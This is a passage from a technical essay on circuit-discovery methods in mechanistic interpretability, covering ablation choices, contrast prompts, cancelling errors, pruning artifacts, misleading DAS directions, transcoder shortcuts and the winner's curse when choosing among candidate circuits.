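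Conmy and colleagues counted the position edge as part of the true circuit, as zero ablation requires, but the three search methods they tested used resample ablation or an approximation to it, so all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and took the resample-ablation circuit as the truth, and all three methods then recovered it perfectly. Even when the program's source code is available, researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

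A made-up model with three components shows how this affects a search. Let its logit difference be

logit difference = A × B + C

A indicates which of two names is right, and is +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the contrast prompt. B indicates that a name should come next. It is 1 on every prompt of the task but averages 0.1 over ordinary text. C adds a little evidence, +0.2 on the original and −0.2 on the contrast, and averages zero. The full model computes A × B + C, which is 4 × 1 + 0.2 = 4.2 on the original prompt. A circuit passes if it recovers at least 90% of that value.

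| Replacement value | B becomes | C becomes | A alone | A and B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrast prompt | 1 | −0.2 | 3.8 (90%) | 3.8 (90%) |
| Mean over task prompts | 1 | 0 | 4.0 (95%) | 4.0 (95%) |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 (10%) | 4.0 (95%) |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 4.0 (95%) |

A search for the smallest passing circuit returns A alone in the first two rows and A with B in the last two. Each result is a legitimate answer to a different question. A alone explains how the model chooses between the names once a name is due, but it is not the whole mechanism. The two means also give different results, so the term "mean ablation" in a methods section is not very informative unless the section also specifies which prompts were averaged.

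### What a contrast prompt hides

If both prompts produce the same signal on an edge, resample ablation of that edge has no effect. Its EAP score is zero because the difference between the two signals is a factor in the score. ACDC measures no rise in the divergence, and a mask method can shrink the mask without worsening the fit. All three kinds of search therefore omit whatever the two prompts share from the circuit, even if the model couldn't do the task without it.

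Two recent studies of copying show how much depends on the design of the prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. The contrast prompt replaces the last five words with different ones so that nothing repeats. A circuit must therefore include the components that detect the repetition.

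Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested a similar behaviour with a different contrast. The prompt contains the word pair A B four times and ends with another A, so the answer is B. The contrast prompt replaces every B with C. A stays in the same places, so a head that attends based on earlier copies of A should attend to the same positions in both prompts. The circuit can then omit the edges that determine where the head attends, and needs only those that carry the copied word. "Copying circuit" would be a fair name for the result in either study.

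Contrast prompts also differ in the answer they favour. On IOI, Senthil Kumar's contrast prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one, so it favours neither answer. With every edge closed, the eight models he tested chose the right name between 49% and 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. For subject-verb agreement, the contrast prompt changes the noun from singular to plural or the reverse. With every edge closed, the models were right only 15% to 38% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would give. A circuit tested this way has to counteract a push towards the wrong verb as well as produce the right one. The later-year task has a neutral version, in which the contrast year ends in 01 and nearly any completion is valid.

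Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, it answered correctly 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they used values resampled from a prompt about another athlete, it answered correctly 0% of the time, because that athlete always plays a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but did much better under mean ablation. This result doesn't refute the researchers who discovered the circuit, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

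Good pairs are also hard to make. The two prompts need the same number of tokens in matching positions, and Senthil Kumar's generators for two of the four tasks discard pairs whose lengths differ. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe pair construction as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit searches mostly to a few standard tasks. Of the thirteen search methods in their software, two run on the original prompts alone, and the other eleven, including ACDC and the EAP family, need pairs.

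### Averages or values from another prompt

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make the most direct argument against paired prompts in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to the parts needed for each of 20 tasks. They replaced each pruned signal with its mean over the whole training distribution.

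In one task, a program sets a variable called, say, current to either an empty set or a string, and the model later has to follow the variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on its type. In the model's circuit, one attention head copies the name current onto the token where the program creates the set. A second head, at the end of the prompt, uses the name to find that token and reads off the type. Each pair of prompts differs in the type but has the same variable name, so resampling activations within a pair preserves the copied name even if the circuit leaves out the first head. Replacing activations with their averages over all of the training data erases the name, so the circuit has to include the copying step. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that paired prompts made good scores much easier to get, but they considered the circuits "qualitatively unsatisfying".

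This objection is strong against those particular pairs but weaker against resampling in general. A contrast prompt with a different variable name, or a value from an unrelated program, would have exposed the missing step. Gao and colleagues concede that accepting any such value is a stricter requirement than accepting the mean, and in their early results it was also much harder to meet.

Gao and colleagues also answer three objections to mean ablation that Chan and colleagues raised in 2022 alongside causal scrubbing, a stricter test of explanations. The first is that averages can put the model in states it never normally reaches. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than help it. The second is that mean ablation affects the score unpredictably. They expect it to add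 noise and lower the score on average, and so rarely to inflate it. The third is that averaging removes variation the model relies on. To guard against this, they check that removing the circuit from the full model destroys performance.

The first two replies are reasonable for a circuit that nobody selected by its score. A search tries many candidates and keeps unusual ones, including circuits that an unnatural state happens to help, so the replies become less convincing as optimisation pressure rises. Gao and colleagues apply a lot of pressure, since their tuning program runs the pruning 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task. Their third check is more useful here because the pruning doesn't optimise it.

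The case for resampling begins with the same worry about unnatural states. If a signal is +1 for one name and −1 for the other, its mean of 0 may be a value that no prompt produces. Senthil Kumar rejects zero ablation for a similar reason. A drop in performance could mean that the edge mattered or merely that the next component received an unfamiliar input. With a contrast prompt, every replacement is a real value, and the replacements fit together because they all come from the same sentence. They also fit the live signals fairly well, because the two prompts share most of their words. But the shared words also cause the blind spot that Gao and colleagues describe, so a researcher can't get this closer fit without the blind spot when using a single pair.

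### Fitting the replacement value

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all do damage beyond the loss of information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects. Deletion is the loss of the information about the prompt that the original signal carried to later components. Spoofing is the damage caused by misleading information in the replacement value, which may suggest a different prompt or contradict the signals that are still live. Only the deletion effect measures whether the model needs the original information.

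To reduce spoofing they replace each signal with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value a that minimises the average loss between the model's output with the signal set to a and its normal output

No replacement value chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement, such as a value from an unrelated sentence, is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one. This guarantee doesn't cover contrast prompts, because they depend on the original prompt and may reveal information about it.

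There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, replacement with the fitted constant did 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 18% as much as with a value from a random task prompt, and 33% as much as with the mean. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the usual methods measure. Of the methods they compared, fitted constants also gave the component ranking closest to the one from contrast prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

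The gap between ablation methods is large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best 1,000-edge circuit under each method. The KL divergence was about 1.5 times as high with contrast prompts as with fitted constants, 2.6 times as high with means and 8.3 times as high with values from random task prompts. "Resample ablation" can therefore give the second-lowest divergence of the four or by far the highest, depending on whether the values come from contrast prompts or random task prompts.

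Fitted constants also make the manual IOI circuit look much better. Under the other ablations, a search finds circuits with fewer edges and about 85% lower divergence than the manual circuit, but with fitted constants the best circuit of the same size is only 29% better. Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of their method, since people chose the manual circuit carefully.

Another reading is that the constants partly make up for components missing from the circuit. Suppose the circuit keeps only A from the three-component model above, and the constant for B can vary. At B = 1.05 the circuit gives 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 on the original prompt and −4.2 on the contrast prompt, which matches the full model exactly. The constant that was supposed to switch B off now compensates for the missing C. A constant can't pass on the answer to a particular prompt, but it can strengthen or weaken the components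 that do.

The scope for such repairs depends on when the constants are fitted. In Li and Janson's mask searches, gradient descent adjusts the constants and the circuit together, which gives the optimiser a second way to raise the score. They did not do this for ACDC and EAP, because fitting new constants for every candidate would take too long. Mueller and colleagues fit one vector per component before the search, for at most 1,000 steps, and then use it wherever a contrast value would go. These constants can't adapt to a particular circuit, but they still supply anything that is the same on every prompt of the task.

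### Changing the ablation after the search

The simplest way to find out whether a circuit depends on the ablation used to find it is to test it with a different ablation. The most striking results so far come from Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* (August 2026), which shrinks circuits by retraining the model. Each round cuts the weakest edges, then trains a small add-on to the weights until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. The method undoes the cut if accuracy falls by more than 0.05 or general language ability suffers. Across four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models. Every edge outside a circuit took its value from the contrast prompt.

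Some of these circuits stop working altogether under mean ablation. The three examples below all complete Python documentation. With contrast prompts, the final condensed circuits for these models score at least 0.97 on this task.

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

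Guessing among the four argument names would give an accuracy of 0.25, so 0.00 means the ablated model consistently picks a wrong name. This looks more like spoofing than lost information. The contrast prompts for this task rename the function's parameters but keep its shape, so the circuits may also have used the closed edges to track which parameter comes next.

Retraining is not the only cause of this sensitivity. Senthil Kumar reports similar sensitivity in circuits from unchanged models when a comparable share of edges is ablated, while circuits that remain faithful under other ablations generally keep most of the graph. He suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated. The table fits that pattern, but three circuits are weak evidence for it.

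The pattern would also explain why some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five models on six tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own, at least for circuits made of heads and MLP layers. They used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Their main circuits are built from the top 10% of components for each prompt, so removing one leaves most of the model running normally. A test that keeps only the circuit replaces nearly everything else, so the replacement values have much more influence.

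Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses it to recheck circuits originally found and tested with mean ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" kept more accuracy than the circuit on several languages when everything else was set to zero. But removing the comparison heads from the full model did much less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, a high score can come from redundancy or from silencing heads that normally interfere.

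### What to fix before a search starts

Two of the six choices follow from the form of the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and testing one that names token positions at those positions. The others depend on the question, so it helps to begin by writing down the question and what the circuit may take as given. The remaining items to record are these:

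- The replacement value. Zero, or a mean over ordinary text, suits the question of why the model produces a name at all, because neither supplies that context for free. A mean over task prompts or a contrast prompt suits the question of which name it picks. Means need no pairs, while contrast prompts keep the signals realistic. Fitted constants do the least incidental damage, but they should be final before the search starts.
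- The rule for making contrast prompts, with a list of what the two prompts share. If the list includes something the explanation should cover, such as the variable name in the Python task, a second kind of contrast prompt should change it. A neutral contrast tests whether the circuit supplies the answer, and an opposite one also tests whether it can overrule a wrong answer.
- The exact prompts, including those behind any average. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from EAP by changing only the names in the IOI sentences, and different circuits from ACDC by changing the order in which it visited the heads in a layer. The order and any random seeds belong in the record too.
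- The formula, the order of averaging and the score of the empty circuit. Averaging before dividing keeps a few extreme prompts from dominating, but it hides the spread, so the scores for single prompts are worth saving as well.
- The rule for choosing thresholds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits for rare and common words. To avoid favouring either, its researchers chose ACDC's threshold on a separate mixed set of words and then used it everywhere.
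- A second ablation that the search never uses, and the score on it that would count as failure. Seth and colleagues warn that a change of ablation can even reverse the ranking of search methods. The second ablation is an independent check only as long as nobody uses its results to pick the winning circuit.

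## How a search can score well with a misleading circuit

A second ablation can show that a circuit's score depends on the test conditions, but not why the circuit scored well. The effects of the omitted components may cancel out, the remaining components may perform different functions than they do in the full model, or the circuit may follow a rule that matches the model's only on the prompts used in the search. Similar problems affect searches for a direction in activation space and for a simpler network to stand in for the model.

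### Errors that cancel

Suppose that components A, B and C contribute +3, +4 and −4 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The full model's logit difference is then 3. If ablation replaces a contribution with zero, the circuits that keep A score as follows:

| Components kept | Logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, B and C | 3 | 100% |
| A and C | −1 | −33% |
| A and B | 7 | 233% |
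| A | 3 | 100% |

Leaving out B makes the model choose "John", and leaving out C more than doubles its preference for "Mary". Leaving out both changes nothing, so A alone gets a perfect score although B and C each matter. A also passes the other two standard tests. Removing it from the full model leaves 4 − 4 = 0, so the circuit looks complete, and a circuit of one component is minimal.

ACDC would avoid the mistake in this example, because either removal alone changes the output. A mask method can shrink B and C together. With masks b and c between 0 and 1, and squared error as the measure of fit, the loss is

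loss = (4b − 4c)² + λ(b + c)

Both masks start at 1, where the first term is zero. Gradient descent lowers them at the same rate to reduce the second term, and they reach zero without the fit ever getting worse.

Large models offer many more chances for omitted components to cancel out. With 20 components that each contribute between −4 and +4, a search can choose among 1,048,576 subsets to leave out. Their totals all lie between −80 and +80, an average of about 6,500 subsets per unit, so a search will usually find many that nearly cancel. Replacing the omitted components with mean values or values from contrast prompts doesn't prevent this, because the circuit can still score well if the changes caused by the replacements cancel, even when the contributions themselves don't.

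A LessWrong commenter reports seeing cancellation when pruning large graphs of a model's computations. In their experience, zero- or mean-ablating enough nodes can produce almost any result with very few nodes left. They suspect that recent work on circuits made of individual neurons has the same problem, but have not checked. Cancellation seems less likely in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which reports near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons. Its method scores neurons separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it would tend to keep B. The completeness result is weaker evidence against cancellation, since A alone is also perfectly complete.

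Cancellation matters most when it fails on other prompts. If C contributes only −1 on a new prompt, the full model's logit difference is 6 and the circuit's is still 3. Scores that average over prompts make the problem harder to see, because B and C need to cancel only on average. A left-out component with a large effect of its own is a warning sign. Restoring left-out components one at a time, or in random groups, will usually reveal such a component. Adversarial ablation searches for the most damaging group.

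### Pruning a weight-sparse model

The most detailed evidence on misleading circuits comes from a replication of Gao and colleagues' work on models with few nonzero weights. In the sparsest of these models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. On average, their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

Each node in these circuits is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

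1. Give every node a number τ between −1 and 1. Keep the node if τ is above zero, and otherwise replace its signal with the mean over the training data. The choice is the same for all prompts and token positions.
2. Run the pruned model on 64 pairs of task prompts and compute its loss.
3. Adjust τ by gradient descent, using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the on-off switch.
4. After training, search for the number of nodes that exactly reaches a target task loss.
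5. Fit one scale and one shift to the final logits, because the pruned model's probabilities are often badly calibrated.

The loss in step 2 is

loss = cross-entropy on the task + c × (number of nodes kept)

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the right answer. The usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86%. The tuning program starts its search for c near 0.0001, where a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the cross-entropy by at least 0.0001.

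This loss rewards right answers without comparing the circuit with the intact model, so a circuit that gets those answers differently from the model is not penalised. Step 5 can also repair some of the damage from pruning, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. They separately check that removing the circuit ruins the model's performance, but this check would not detect a circuit like A.

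### Circuits that work differently from the model

The replication, posted on LessWrong, used small models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing the pronoun in sentences such as "when Rita went home, she", a simplified version of IOI, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model on the first two tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable.

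The author then gave the algorithm the nonsensical task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means an accuracy above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The author found the difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. The circuit does use the model's real ability to distinguish male from female names, which the model needs to choose pronouns. Pruning seems to have connected that information to two arbitrary words by choosing which other nodes to remove.

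On the real pronoun task, one attention head in the intact model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit uses the same head but has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging their signals over the sentence gives a weak copy of the name's signal. An explanation based on this circuit would miss how the model finds the name.

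Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In one IOI circuit, a first-layer node responds negatively to female names, but in the intact model it responds positively to male ones. Another node detects the gender of the first name and suppresses "him" when that name is female, but in the intact model its signal at the last word doesn't depend on the first name. In a circuit for the punctuation task, a node separates questions from other sentences only after pruning.

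A researcher who studies only the pruned model could describe each of these nodes correctly and still be wrong about what they do in the intact model. Checking for this takes little compute. The researcher can run both models on the same prompts and compare each node's signals, along with the attention patterns. A large difference shows that a node's description in the pruned model doesn't apply to the intact model.

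The author also tried a numerical test that ranks all nodes by how much the loss rises when each is ablated alone, then counts how many of the top nodes, say the top 20, are in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. Cancellation would produce this result, but the author suggests another explanation. Many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning, so they may act like constants that keep later signals in their normal range.

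### Rescaling by the final layer norm

Before computing the logits, transformers apply a final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size (in these models, the root mean square of its entries). This rescaling can make a weak signal look strong after pruning.

Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has a size of 50. The signal after rescaling is 10/50 = 0.2. A pruned circuit keeps only two of the nodes, so its signal before rescaling is 1. If pruning has also shrunk the stream to a size of 5, the signal after rescaling is 1/5 = 0.2, so the two nodes appear to have the same effect as all 20.

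The replication found that the residual stream was indeed smaller in the pruned models. To remove the effect, the author froze the layer norms. The program runs the intact model first, saves the sizes it divides by, and reuses them in the pruned run. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 1/50 = 0.02. Freezing led to much larger circuits at the same loss, so much of the apparent compactness came from rescaling.

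The replication set removed nodes to zero instead of the mean, because zero usually gave much smaller circuits. The author later suggested that means might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Zeros probably shrink the residual stream more than means, so the layer-norm effect may be weaker in the original work. One can check this for any particular circuit by comparing the size of the stream before and after pruning.

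### The wrong rule on the right prompts

In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun has to match the first name. For "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right answer is "him". All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

If both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The larger of the two models in this test was right 89% of the time with names of different genders and 81% with names of the same gender. It must therefore rely mainly on the first rule, though the gap means it may also use the second to some extent.

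The author pruned this model 100 times, varying the random starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these contained only the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, where the full model averaged 0.81. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that did much better on these prompts, so the score on the search prompts could not distinguish the two kinds.

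Freezing the layer norms helped the larger model's circuits on same-gender prompts but made the smaller model's circuits worse. The author found the second result surprising but still recommends freezing because it prevents one kind of cheating, though not others. The author tuned the pruning settings once per model and task, then used them for all 100 runs, so the two models may differ only because the chosen settings happened to work better for one of them.

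Low scores on prompts where the two rules give different answers are a sign that a search has found the wrong rule, as are large differences between repeated searches. Choosing those prompts requires someone to think of the other rule. Comparing searches only takes more runs, but it won't reveal the problem if every run finds the same wrong rule.

The author criticises the pruning algorithm and takes no position on sparse training itself. The criticisms also don't show that the published circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that tracks how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the intact model, and it did. The pruning loss did not reward this result, so it is good evidence for this particular mechanism.

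Older work that found subnetworks able to do image tasks inside networks with random weights partly motivated the replication. A commenter objected that this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis. Someone who searches through enough random pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but its shape can still tell us what it is for. The author replied that the hypothesis is about subnetworks that become accurate after further training, while those in the older work needed none, and the commenter accepted the correction. The screw analogy still has some force, because a circuit in a trained model may well be there for a reason. But if random weights can also produce high scores, a high score is not evidence of that reason. Random-weight controls show how much of the score a search can achieve on an untrained network.

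### Directions that open an unused pathway

Some searches look inside a component for the direction in which it stores a piece of information. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so its state at one position is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a feature may correspond to any direction in that space. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find one. It takes the state on one prompt, replaces the part along a direction v with the value from another prompt, and adjusts v until the model answers as if the feature had changed:

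patched state = state + v × (v · other state − v · state)

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

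If x = 1 and we patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch carries the information that the input has changed from the first unit into the dormant second unit.

Real MLP layers have many dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, the layer's output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the space of those activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for information about which name comes first, both in the eighth MLP layer, which contributes little to IOI, and in the residual stream after it. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong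 name is ahead on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream has no fully disconnected part, so the researchers instead removed what the main name-copying heads cannot read. The direction found there keeps most of its effect in both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence patterns, so overfitting doesn't explain the result.

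The same result can also be read as cancellation. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) contribute +x and −x to the output, and the third unit adds another x. A patch along only one of the first two changes its contribution but not the other's, so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues doubt that real MLP layers contain many useful signals that cancel so exactly. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions come from the geometry and not from anything the layer has learned.

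Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, the toy network does compute x − x + x, and a good method should be able to discover that. They also argue that the test for disconnected parts rejects correct directions. When they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, only 20% of the direction's effect remains, and the output in the example is 1.8 instead of 5.

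That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. The patching formula requires rescaling the vector to length 1, which gives the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has only one output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test is any good, and the results for GPT-2 are better evidence.

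Wu and colleagues object more strongly to those results. They take the search to have found nothing, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Logit differences can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, with the rest on the other name, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the log-odds matters. Both points are fair, but 46.7% is still a misleading measure of how much the layer normally contributes.

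Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which they searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues' objection is convincing here, because a direction trained and tested on a single pair can encode "give the other answer".

### Planted pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the problem more generally. Many interventions push a model's internal state outside its normal range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer.

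In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to measure how often a search exploits them. Each planted unit has a threshold above any value it receives on the benchmark prompts, so it stays inactive in ordinary runs but may activate during an intervention. Switching the units off shows whether a successful patch depended on them.

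On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed single neurons outside their normal range. The share was 6% to 25% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The strength of the model's own signal also matters. On subject-verb agreement, where that signal is strong, DAS mostly did not rely on the pathways in GPT-2, but this was not true in the larger models.

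Measuring how far the patched state lies from normal states did not help identify misleading patches. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through planted pathways were usually closer to normal states than patches that worked through genuine ones. Liu and Chen used a better test, in which they restricted each neuron in the later layers to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This worked well for pathways that push single neurons out of range, but was unreliable for those that produce unusual combinations of neuron values.

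They also added a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers to the DAS objective. On GPT-2's pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on out-of-range pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from using the directions the model normally uses, the penalty helped much less, and nearly all of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

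In unmodified models, the same test found almost no standard interventions that depended on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When DAS had to avoid its first solution and the state's main direction of variation, 49 of its 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such neurons. Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. The test detects at most 2.6% of successes that rely on unusual combinations, so it can't show that such cases are rare. The experiments show that a search will take a planted shortcut when that is easier than the model's own route, but they don't show how often ordinary models contain one.

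The simplest checks for anyone using DAS are to remove the disconnected part of the direction and to patch the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch there.

### Several steps rewritten as one

The last kind of search trains a new network to imitate the model. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then trace circuits through these features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes to the output of its own layer, while features in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to all later layers, which avoids listing the same feature many times when several layers strengthen it together.

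*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that this freedom can hide steps of a computation. The researchers' post on LessWrong describes the main experiment, a two-layer network built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where a XOR b is true if exactly one of a and b is true. The first layer has four neurons that work out the two XORs. The second has one neuron, which checks whether both are true.

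The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder used the first layer's results to compute the second, as the network does. The cross-layer transcoder had eight active features, all in the first layer, which acted as a lookup table. Four recognised the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. These features produced the final answer directly, so the traced circuit shows only one step, although the network takes two. Ablating the network's second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

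The training loss encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little penalty for extra outputs. In one common version, the penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to their own layer have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while one feature that writes the same two vectors has a penalty of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Versions that limit only the number of active features add no penalty for the second output.

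The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a per-layer transcoder had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the effect of circuits traced with a cross-layer transcoder came from the first two layers, whereas all layers contributed about equally in circuits traced with per-layer transcoders.

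The two methods can also give different explanations of the same answer. Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer circuit looks like pure memorisation, with early features that recognise particular words and lead almost directly to the answer. The per-layer circuit combines features for words about selling with more general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The general features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Changing their strength made the model predict "selling" instead, and a similar change worked on an invented licence.

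This suggests that the general features are real, but it doesn't prove that the per-layer circuit is right. The researchers concede that the model may really have memorised the passage and that the per-layer transcoder may have invented the intermediate steps. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online interpretability papers, describes a toy problem in which a transcoder works differently from the network it imitates, even though two neurons are enough to compute the answer exactly. So agreement between the two kinds of transcoder would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the circuit is right.

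Commenters on the post asked whether the missing steps matter if the transcoder reproduces the network perfectly. One suggested trying inputs other than true and false, where a lookup table might fail. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the network gets its answer, and that two different methods could agree on new inputs too. They proposed a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, but had not tested it. A commenter who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers.

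A large surplus of active features in early layers is a warning sign, especially if a later layer has active neurons but no active features. The direct test is to block the signal from one layer to the next in the original model. If both layers merely strengthen the same feature, the behaviour should survive. If the behaviour fails, the second layer was using the first layer's result, and a circuit that shows a single step is incomplete.

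## Picking the highest-scoring candidate

Many searches end with a pool of circuits. Khadka's policy produces sixteen per behaviour, and anyone who tries several seeds, thresholds or prompt samples also gets a pool. Researchers usually then keep the circuit with the highest faithfulness score. That score will usually be too high, even if the circuit is the best in the pool. The circuit may also not be the best, because the worse of two circuits sometimes scores higher.

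### Why the winner's score is too high

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. Even if bidders' guesses are right on average, the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01, according to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026).

Suppose that N circuits are equally good, and that each score equals the circuit's quality plus a chance error with standard deviation e. The winner is then simply the circuit with the largest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest one is on average e × m(N), where

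m(N) = N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. The integral, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives in a more general form, covers the case where one error equals x and the other N − 1 are smaller. The factor N is there because any of the circuits could be the one with the largest error. For quick estimates, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer

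m(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This gives 2.0 standard deviations for 30 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good circuits therefore looks 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. A search over 30 seeds already produces nearly two thirds of that inflation.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of s, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and only part of the winner's lead over the average is real. That part is

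h² = s² / (s² + e²)

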